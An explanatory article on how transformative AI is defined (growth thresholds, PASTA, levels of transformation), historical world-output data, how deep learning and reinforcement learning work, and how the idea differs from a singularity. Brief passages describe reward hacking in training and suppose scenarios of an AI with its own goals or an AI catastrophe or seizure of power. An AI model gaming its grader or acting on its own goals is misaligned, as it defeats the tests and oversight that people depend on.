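# Transformative AI: its definition by economic and technological acceleration, and whether deep learning can reach it

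## Growth, deep learning and the other terms needed

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, introduced this wording in 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser stresses that its staff mean a far larger change than people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution". Could AI change the pace of economic and technological progress as the industrial revolution did, and could today's methods produce such AI? Nearly all of the leading systems are built with deep learning, a family of techniques, and researchers disagree about how far variants of it can go. Discussing both questions requires some terms from economics and computer science.

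### Measuring growth

Economists measure the size of an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), which Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* defines as all the value that producers in a country or region add in a year by making goods and providing services. Counting only the value added avoids counting the same flour twice, once when the miller sells it and again as part of the baker's loaf. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDPs. To compare these figures across years and places, statisticians adjust for inflation and for differences in prices between countries.

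The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at that rate. For a growth rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), and dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation when the rate is small. Because growth compounds, small differences in the rate lead to large differences in output over time.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after 20 years (today = 1) |
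|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 70 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.8 |
| 15% | 5 | 16 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 190 |

The 3% row is close to the world economy's current growth rate. The 30% row is included because Open Philanthropy researchers have used growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the current rate, as a numerical proxy for TAI.

Output can rise because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings, or because they get more out of the same labour and capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the last of these, as output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists can't observe it directly, so they estimate its growth by taking the growth in output and subtracting the growth in labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital 4% and hours worked 1%, and capital earns 30% of income. Capital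 then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1.1 points for TFP. Better technology is the main long-run source of TFP growth, but the estimate also picks up changes in regulation, idle factories and measurement errors.

### The long-run record

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put together a GWP series that reaches back into prehistory, mainly from published population estimates and from the income estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison. His figures imply these average growth rates:

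| Period | GWP, start to end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 1.6 to 78 | 0.04% | about 1,800 |
| 1–1700 | 78 to 397 | 0.1% | about 730 |
| 1700–1820 | 397 to 741 | 0.5% | about 130 |
| 1820–1870 | 741 to 1,128 | 0.8% | about 80 |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 to 2,767 | 2.1% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 to 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 |
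| 1973–2000 | 16,009 to 36,806 | 3.1% | 22 |
| 2000–2019 | 36,806 to about 73,600 | 3.7% | 19 |

Growth ran near 0.1% a year before 1700, approached 1% in the middle of the nineteenth century, doubled before the First World War, and has stayed at 3% or somewhat more in recent decades. *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, emphasizes that growth of a few percent a year feels normal but is only a couple of hundred years old.

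Most early economic growth was population growth. Between 1 CE and 1700, the population in Roodman's series rises from 168 million to 603 million, while income per head rises only from $467 to $658. Even in the eighteenth century, when the economy grew by 0.5% a year, nearly all of the growth came from population. This helps to explain why *The Maddison Project* (2024), from the Groningen research centre that maintains Maddison's data (GGDC), dates the acceleration of the world economy to after 1820.

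The table also shows that the rate peaked between 1950 and 1973 and then fell. Part of the past century's fast growth came from poorer countries catching up with richer ones by adopting existing techniques, and such growth ends when the gap closes. In the United States, long at or near the technological frontier, output per head has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a record Roodman calls remarkably steady. Inventions over that period, including electricity and the computer, sustained this rate without raising it much.

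The early rows are rough estimates. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, explains that most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so an estimate of output before then is mostly an estimate of population. The figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year. Between the few dates for which Maddison estimated income, Roodman assumes that income moved in step with population. As a result, world income per head falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, across the Black Death, although historians think that income in Europe rose after it. The population counts are also uncertain. The margin of error in one database he draws on is 25% either way for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

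The economic historian Gregory Clark, reviewing Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy 1-2030 AD*, goes further and calls the numbers for the years before 1820 "fictions". He mainly objects to Maddison's $400 figure for subsistence. At 1990 American prices, $400 buys about three quarters of a kilogram of bread a day, or 1,500 kilocalories. Anthropologists who recorded the diets of surviving hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators found a median of 2,340 kilocalories a day, much of it from meat. Clark points out that if Maddison had put subsistence at $700, income per head would show no growth between 1 CE and 1820.

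This is a serious objection to any claim about early living standards, but it affects the growth rate of total output much less. If income had stayed at $700 throughout, population growth alone would still give about 0.075% a year from 1 CE to 1700, against 0.1% in the table. Using the extremes of the error margins for population at both dates gives a rate between 0.05% and 0.19%. Growth cannot have been anywhere near modern levels, because 1% a year over those seventeen centuries would have multiplied output about 22 million times.

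But the data are too uncertain for reliable comparisons between one early period and another. The table shows growth speeding up after 1 CE, but if output that year was 75% higher than estimated, which is within the margin of error, growth averaged about 0.045% a year both in the ten thousand years before it and in the fifteen hundred years after. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE in one influential population series to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He judges most premodern growth data "extremely unreliable", but thinks we can be confident that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution.

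Modern figures are also imperfect, because price statistics don't fully account for goods that are new or much better than before. To allow for this, the economist Brad De Long added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. Roodman left out this adjustment because goods also improved before 1800 and he had no way to measure by how much.

### How deep learning works

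Ordinary software follows instructions that a person wrote. Cold Takes gives the example of the chess program Deep Blue, whose programmers specified what made a position good, including nine points for capturing the opponent's queen. In machine learning, programmers instead write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program does the task well.

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning in which those numbers belong to a neural network with many layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The results become inputs to the next layer. The network's abilities depend on its weights, and a large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has many billions of them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts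 them.

Suppose one step of that training uses the sentence "She poured the tea into a cup". The network receives everything up to "a" and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then calculates the loss, a measure of error equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If the network gave "cup" 20%, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If it gave "cup" 100%, the loss is zero.

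The program then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. These slopes together make up the gradient. Every weight now takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.500 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.498. This change alone lowers the loss by about 0.004. Updating all the weights at once might lower the loss to 1.56, which would make the probability of "cup" 21%. The numbers are invented and the improvement is tiny, but this is a real procedure, called gradient descent. In practice, each step averages the slopes over a large batch of passages so that the weights don't shift too far towards fitting the latest sentence.

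Pretraining repeats this step over a large body of text, which for the largest models means trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the next token. The text includes proofs, computer programs and chemistry lessons, and a network predicts these better if its weights come to encode something about mathematics, code and chemistry. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it will not reliably do what a user asks.

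Developers then train the model further, and much of this training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from graded attempts. The model might make eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and a grader (an answer key, a program that runs tests, another model or a person) scores each one. If two are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. In one common version, the training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two right attempts more probable, in proportion to the 0.75 they scored above the average, and the tokens in the six wrong attempts somewhat less probable.

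Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a solution that no human has written down, which predicting existing text does not directly do. But if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the weights don't change. The method also strengthens whatever earns a high grade, so a trick that earns one without solving the problem is reinforced as much as a correct solution.

Training compute, the usual measure of the effort that goes into training a model, is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training takes. For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the slopes. Some designs use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and the rule then counts only those. A model that uses all of its 100 billion weights on each of 10 trillion tokens of text would need about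 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in roughly seventeen days. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute because the model has to generate attempts before they can be graded. Compute matters to forecasters because it can be counted and because researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate it to a model's error.

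Two more terms describe how capable the resulting systems might become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the intellectual tasks that a human can do. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions depend only on ability, so a system could meet either one and still not affect GWP if it were never used outside the laboratory.

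## How transformative AI is defined by its effects

A definition by effects specifies a change in the world and leaves open what kind of system causes it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arrived at one while choosing causes for Open Philanthropy to fund. The organisation was willing to back long shots, so he asked what the most significant developments in history had been and whether AI could match them. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People had brought about both largely by inventing and spreading new technologies, and both had happened within roughly the last ten thousand years, which he took as a reason not to dismiss a third as impossible.

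### Karnofsky's rough and detailed definitions

Under Karnofsky's rough definition, AI is transformative if it brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it satisfies any one of three conditions.

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
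- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The first two conditions concern what AI *could* do, and only the third describes an effect alone. Karnofsky made unaided research the test in the first condition to separate future AI from the systems of 2016. He did not mean that scientists would step aside, since they might make faster progress working with such systems. The second condition concerns ability and cost, so AI could meet it before anyone had lost a job.

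Karnofsky's second condition fixes the list of tasks at 2016, which keeps the threshold from shifting as people take up new work. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) raise this problem in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, where they discuss the investor Vinod Khosla's proposed threshold of AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. They note that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800. People moved on to other tasks, so a share measured afresh each year would hide most of the change. But machines could still work through a fixed list slowly, as they did with the work of 1800. Karnofsky claims only that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, and says that neither strictly implies the other.

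People also disagree on how much automation is enough for AI to count as transformative. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, found that surveys usually ask when AI will match people at some share of tasks between 80% and 100%. Researchers at Google DeepMind thought rapid social change might begin earlier, with a general system that outperforms half of skilled adults.

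Karnofsky wanted a broader term than AGI or superintelligence. He expected either to meet at least the second condition, but AI could also transform the world by outperforming people in a few fields while lacking most other human abilities. He imagined systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, and others that make mass surveillance cheap by interpreting huge amounts of data with little labour. Such systems could bring different benefits and dangers from those of a superintelligence. They also add routes by which transformative AI might arrive, which mattered to his estimate of at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. He left machine consciousness aside because a system without it could still change the world.

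### How large a change

The rough definition doesn't specify how large a "comparable" change must be. To show the scale that he and his colleagues had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In these charts, the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It also far exceeds the change after the later waves of invention that some writers count as second and third industrial revolutions. On this reading, AI as important as electricity would not count as transformative.

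Muehlhauser also distinguishes the time when AI makes such a change more or less inevitable from the later time when people live through it. Open Philanthropy's forecasts are about the earlier time. Muehlhauser's charts show the change's order of magnitude but set no threshold, so two people could disagree about whether the same future qualified as transformative.

### A tenfold acceleration of growth

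In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra defined it as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the industrial revolution. She based a numerical cut-off on growth in world output, which was about ten times faster after 1850 than before 1700. A similar acceleration now would raise growth from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%. At 20%, the world economy doubles in less than four years. Cotra called this a very extreme standard, since most economists would rule out even 6% growth this century.

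The factor of ten depends on the years she compares. In Roodman's estimates, growth rose fourfold, from 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820 to 2.1% between 1870 and 1913. A factor of four would put the threshold at about 8 to 12% a year.

Cotra's definition covers software that would cause the acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable, whether or not they actually do. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she explained that developers might keep a powerful system for military advantage instead of selling it, in which case nobody would see the growth it could have produced. Her forecast is therefore for the year someone develops the system, regardless of what its owners do with it. The disadvantage is that nobody can observe what would have happened if people had used the software more widely.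 Growth of 20% would settle the matter, but growth of 3% could mean either that the AI was too weak or that people were not using it.

She treats growth only as a proxy. In a footnote to her report, she allows for AI that transforms the world without making GDP behave in this way. In the Future of Life Institute interview, she also said she had lowered her bar for "what transformative even means". She had earlier given much weight to the idea that AI would need to learn new things as efficiently as people do. She now thought that AI able to do most software engineering might be enough, even if it relied on having memorised far more code than any programmer has seen. Such AI would speed up AI research and so bring forward the systems that could accelerate the whole economy. By this looser standard, AI can be transformative before growth speeds up, because of the later systems it helps bring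 about.

### Automated research

In *The Most Important Century* (2021), Karnofsky loosely describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He concentrates on one way of getting there, which he calls PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. This is more demanding than his first condition of 2016, under which AI had to be able to develop only one sufficiently important technology. It is less demanding than the automation of all labour, because people might still be better or cheaper as nurses, builders or judges.

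Karnofsky's definition of PASTA has no numerical threshold. He expects PASTA to bring faster progress than people have ever seen, partly because AI that improves technology can also improve AI. But his definition would also cover systems that raised the pace of research only slightly. The claim that automated research would lead to very rapid growth is separate from the definition and needs its own evidence.

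### Three levels of transformation

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) begins its definition with irreversibility. A change counts as transformative only if no group could undo it in practice, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Nobody could now abolish electricity without a catastrophic loss of life, and nobody can return warfare to its state before nuclear weapons. Many people who call AI transformative mean something much smaller, and the paper cites a Deloitte report on finance and a White House statement that AI was already transforming American life and business.

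Irreversibility alone isn't enough to make a change important, since typists have also been stuck with the QWERTY keyboard since the 1870s. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also consider how many areas of life a change affects and how extreme it is, which gives them three levels:

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, irreversibly | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
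| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | As above, with radical changes in measures of human progress, or the reversal of trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The top level matches what Karnofsky and Muehlhauser mean by transformative AI. The middle level is also called "transformative AI" but has a much lower bar, so someone who predicts it may be predicting a change on the scale of electricity. At every level, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count any technology with the *potential* for such effects, because nobody can be certain of them in advance. They thought that wider use of existing surveillance technology could reach the lowest level without further technical progress. They thought the top level would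 probably require AI that could perform most economically relevant tasks, either as one system or as many separate services.

The earlier definitions they collected differ even more. In 2018, Horowitz defined transformative AI as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Under this definition, a superintelligence would not be transformative AI, however much it changed the world.

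### Productivity growth

Economists have looked for thresholds they could check against national statistics. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adopted Karnofsky's rough definition and added that the transition should be much faster than the earlier ones. They listed several possible tests that were more exact, including AI that could do everything a remote worker does and output growth of at least 30% a year. They also warned that no single indicator was likely to have a sharp boundary.

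*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) is a working paper that has since appeared in *Communications of the ACM*. According to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, it defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. Such AI might do so by introducing new goods and production processes, making cognitive labour abundant, or creating new kinds of economic organisation.

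Comparing this threshold with Cotra's takes some arithmetic. If capital earns 30% of income and labour 70%, then:

output growth = TFP growth + 0.3 × capital growth + 0.7 × labour growth

Suppose labour grows by 1% a year and capital grows as fast as output. If output grows by 3%, capital contributes 0.9 points, labour 0.7 and TFP the remaining 1.4. If TFP growth triples to 4.2%, output growth settles at 7%, with capital adding 2.1 points and labour 0.7. If TFP growth rises fivefold to 7%, output growth settles at 11%. On these assumptions, the economists' threshold corresponds to world growth of 7 to 11% a year, just over a third of Cotra's 20 to 30%.

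AI could also make output grow very fast with little change in TFP, because computers and robots are capital and an economy can grow by building more of them. If machines did nearly all the work and capital earned 95% of income, the same TFP growth of 1.4% would support output growth of 29% a year, provided that investment kept the capital stock growing at that pace. AI that created such an economy would meet Cotra's definition but not the economists'.

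Official statistics could also miss part of the effect. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that GDP leaves out free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. For the conference behind that volume, the three editors described transformative AI by its abilities rather than its effects. They asked contributors to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, uses for millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in nearly every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. Contributors then had to work out how such systems would affect the economy, a question that a definition based on total factor productivity would have partly answered in advance.

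Trammell and Korinek use a broader test in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. Industrialised countries have long had fairly stable growth in output per head and a fairly stable share of income going to labour. AI may be transformative by breaking either pattern, so a collapse in labour's share would count even if growth did not change.

Companies use the label for smaller accelerations than Cotra had in mind. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. A 32% rise over four years is about 7% growth a year, or about 10% a year if it comes on top of ordinary growth. These rates are near the economists' threshold and at most about half of Cotra's lower figure.

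### Three test cases

The main definitions have these thresholds:

| Definition | Threshold | Does the effect have to occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough, with Muehlhauser on its size | A transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Yes |
| Karnofsky, detailed | Unaided science behind a revolutionary technology; or tasks worth over half of 2016 wages; or an AI-centred technology that drives the transition | Not under the condition on tasks |
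| Cotra | World growth of about 20 to 30% a year | No, if profitable use would cause it |
| PASTA | Automation of essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology | No |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, top level | Irreversible, broad and extreme change | No, potential is enough |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | TFP growth at least 3 to 5 times its historical average | Yes |

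Would AI count as transformative in each of these three hypothetical cases? In the first, AI raises world growth from 3% to 10% a year and keeps it there for decades. In the second, AI could do most human work, including research, at a competitive cost, but laws and caution keep nearly all of it out of use. In the third, after a period of ordinary growth, AI kills most of humanity or gives a small group permanent control of the world.

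| Definition | Growth rises from 3% to 10% | Capable AI, barely deployed | Catastrophe or seizure of power, no prior growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough | Yes, if it lasts | Not yet | Yes |
| Karnofsky, detailed | Depends on how AI does it | Yes | Yes, if AI-centred technology is the main driver |
| Cotra, growth test | No, unless wider use would bring 20% | Yes, if use would raise growth tenfold | Only if the AI could also have raised growth tenfold |
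| PASTA | Only if AI can automate research | Yes | Only if AI can automate research |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, top level | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Yes, if capital grows in step with output | No | No |

Growth of 10% a year would multiply output by about 117 in fifty years. In Roodman's series, world output took about two centuries, from 1820 to 2019, to grow about a hundredfold. Growth of 10% a year would therefore almost certainly be comparable to the industrial revolution, yet it is only half of Cotra's lower figure. She multiplies a growth rate that the industrial revolution had already raised, so her threshold requires more than a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

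Whether an unused AI system counts as transformative depends on why it is unused. A system that cost more to run than the people it could replace would meet neither Cotra's test nor Karnofsky's condition on tasks, because both involve cost. A system still qualifies if only a law or a cautious owner prevents its use. Convergence Analysis stresses that AI need not transform society as soon as it is developed, though the delay could be short. People have adopted recent technologies faster than older ones, and an AI agent with its own goals might not need anyone to adopt it.

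The largest gap in the growth-based definitions is that they can miss a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks this could happen without the economy accelerating first. Two of Convergence Analysis's examples of transformative AI are also catastrophes. In one, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and keep itself in power. In the other, someone uses AI to develop and spread a virus that kills nearly all humans. The group defines transformative AI as AI that causes significant and irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, which covers both examples without mentioning growth.

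The "if" in Cotra's definition means that it covers some catastrophes. A general system able to overpower humanity could presumably also have done a great deal of profitable work, so it would count even if growth never accelerated. A narrow tool for surveillance or biological design might do as much harm without being able to raise growth by much, and then only her footnote would cover it. Karnofsky wrote his third condition with surveillance and weapons in mind. A government that waited for growth to accelerate before taking precautions might get no warning of a catastrophe.

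### Vinding's objections and Karnofsky's reply

The philosopher Magnus Vinding has argued that these definitions are too vague for how people use them. Many developments could count as bringing about a qualitatively different future. The comparison with the industrial revolution is a little more specific, but nobody has said how to measure an impact on the world's trajectory. Vinding notes that the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, a common dating of the industrial revolution. It grew about thirtyfold in the 80 years from 1940 to 2020, when the Soviet Union also fell and China rose. Much of the later growth could not have happened without software, so someone could claim that existing software has already brought about a transition comparable to the industrial revolution.

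Vinding uses De Long's estimates, which include the allowance for new and better goods that Roodman left out. Roodman's series implies roughly 1.6-fold growth in the earlier period and sixteenfold growth in the later one. Both figures are lower than Vinding's, but the later growth factor is still about ten times the earlier one.

Vinding's comparison measures how much output grew, but the industrial revolution stands out because growth sped up and stayed faster. Most of the growth it led to came after 1840. Growth since 1940 has been high but has not kept accelerating, and it peaked between 1950 and 1973, before most firms had computers. A definition based on a tenfold acceleration therefore excludes existing software, and Vinding accepts that this definition seems more precise than the others.

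He objects to it because, even if growth did rise tenfold, it might be hard to show that software was responsible. Several causes would probably have worked together, as they arguably did in the industrial revolution, and software might be critical to a boom while its share of the economy stayed the same. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge a version of this problem, finding no consensus that any single technology has ever caused a radical transformation by itself. They suggest that AI may differ because it is a method that produces a cluster of technologies.

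Vinding's more important objection is that a growth test misses slow transformations. World output might grow by only 1% a year for 150 years, a little more than fourfold. Over that time AI could still change what the world's institutions value, or permanently fix one set of values in place, and these are among the outcomes that worry people most. The agricultural revolution partly supports his objection. In the ten thousand years up to 1 CE, as farming spread, world output took about 1,800 years to double on Roodman's estimates, so anyone watching for a sudden jump in growth could easily have missed it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), by contrast, describes transformative AI as technology that could match the industrial revolution "but with far greater speed and scope", which would exclude Vinding's slow scenario.

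He makes a related point about PASTA. Machines already do calculations, simulations and illustrations that scientists used to do by hand, and a scientist from the past might say that machines have taken over most of the work. Going from 90% to 99% automation could also take years and leave growth close to its usual rate.

Karnofsky agreed that the term was vague and that he could not simply give it to expert forecasters as a question. He still thought it described something important, and he had not seen a better way to describe it. He believed that most people could get a good idea of what he meant from Cotra's definition, including its footnote. On PASTA, he held that enough automation would make scientific progress dramatically faster than ever before, but he conceded that this was neither self-evident nor tightly proven. Vinding was not persuaded, and asked why a concept unsuitable for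 forecasts that anyone could later check would be suitable for estimating the year in which transformative AI will arrive.

He is right that a date for transformative AI means little without a stated test. A system could meet Cotra's condition on the day its developers finish it but have no effect on total factor productivity for years, and 10% growth would probably meet the economists' test but not hers. The vagueness is less harmful for Karnofsky's original purpose, which was to decide whether a possibility was important enough to work on. He needed to consider explosive growth, slow loss of control and sudden catastrophe together, and a growth threshold precise enough to check would have excluded some of them.

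## How this definition differs from a singularity

Many people call the arrival of very powerful AI "the singularity". Writers use the word for at least four claims, about machine intelligence, the limits of prediction, the pace of technology and the shape of a mathematical curve. A person can accept one of these and reject the rest, and AI could be transformative even if all four are false.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

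The claim about intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He did not attach an economic growth rate to the explosion or say that its result would be impossible to foresee, and he hoped the machine might be docile enough to explain how to control it.

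The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made unpredictability central to the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, "our models must be discarded". He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and thought it would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps transforming the world within months or even days. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he thought superhuman minds could come from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain.

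Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is mainly about accelerating change. Kurzweil extrapolates the exponential improvement of computers and other information technologies to a point, which he dates to 2045, when machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and people merge with it. He expects change to be very fast then, but not infinitely fast. He is also confident enough in the trends to forecast the singularity decades ahead, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that prediction will fail.

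In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. An economic singularity in this sense is defined only by output becoming infinite and does not require any particular kind of mind.

| Claim | Minds | Speed | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Machines far beyond any human | Each machine designs a better one, at no stated rate | No claim that it is unforeseeable |
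| Limit on prediction (Vinge) | Superhuman, through AI or another route | Possibly months or days | Existing models fail |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Machines surpass people and merge with them | Very fast but finite | Trends give a date |
| Mathematical singularity | None specified | Infinite at a definite time | The equation gives a date |
| TAI | Any AI with large enough effects | At least comparable to the industrial revolution | No claim |

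TAI therefore does not require superintelligence, an infinite growth rate or a sudden break. Many systems of roughly human ability could transform the economy by working cheaply and in huge numbers, and growth could take decades to reach the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition. Vinge would not call that a singularity, because he considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he expected a glut of technology that people would never properly absorb. Conversely, a singularity caused by biological enhancement would not be TAI, because AI would not have caused it.

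### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People often describe any fast growth as exponential, but exponential growth has a constant rate. An economy that grows by 3% a year forever becomes enormous, yet it never speeds up in percentage terms and is finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth has a rate that rises with the size of the economy:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is output, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^b. If b is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. For any b above 0, the solution is

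Y(t) = Y₀ × (1 − b·g·t)^(−1/b)

where Y₀ and g are today's output and growth rate. The expression in brackets shrinks to zero after 1/(b·g) years, and at that moment output is infinite. With growth of 3% today, this takes 33 years if b = 1 and 67 years if b = 0.5.

Output can become infinite by a definite date because each doubling takes less time than the last. With b = 1, output first doubles after 16.7 years. The growth rate has then doubled too, so the next doubling takes 8.3 years and the one after that 4.2. Infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

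| Growth rate at that moment | Years from now, b = 1 | Output (today = 1) | Years from now, b = 0.5 | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6% | 17 | 2 | 33 | 4 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| 300% | 33.0 | 100 | 66 | 10,000 |
| Infinite | 33.3 | Infinite | 66.7 | Infinite |

If growth is hyperbolic, its rate reaches ten times today's when nine tenths of the time until output becomes infinite has passed. Output is still finite at that point, at 10 times today's level if this takes 30 years or 100 times if it takes 60. Steady growth of 3% would multiply output by only 2.4 in 30 years and 5.9 in 60.

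No real economy can follow such a curve to its end, because energy and materials are finite. The equation also assumes that every increase in output raises growth immediately, but people take time to adopt inventions. Roodman shows the effect of delays with an economy that invests once a generation. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, every input doubles. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is then four times as large, so in the second generation each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. In the third, output reaches 1,764. Growth keeps accelerating, but output is finite after any number of generations.

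A limit that rules out infinite growth may still allow 30% annual growth, so an economy's growth rate could rise tenfold before the economy left its hyperbolic curve. It could also leave the curve much earlier. In one of Roodman's simulations, production depletes natural resources and explosive growth turns into collapse. World population left its own hyperbolic curve without collapsing.

### Curves fitted to history

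In 1960, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they apparently chose as a joke. But according to Roodman, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) traced population back a million years and proposed an explanation for the acceleration. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. Better techniques then feed more people, who have more ideas. Kremer found that the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size, so b was about 1. A reader of Roodman's essay notes that this pattern failed in the last couple of centuries because people above a certain income stopped turning economic gains into larger families. Kremer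 adjusted his model to allow for this.

Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to output instead of population, using his series from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks whose effects carry forward, so a plague or an early invention can shift all later history. In one of his simulated histories the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not by 5000 CE. His best estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of his colleagues, the same model gives a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

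The narrow range is misleading because it leaves out the possibility that the model itself is wrong, and Roodman found signs that it is. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures. In similar tests, output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, but surprisingly low at every data point since 1990. By the equation above with b = 0.55, and ignoring random shocks, output would reach infinity in 2047 only if it were growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. The world averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019, which would move the date to about 2068.

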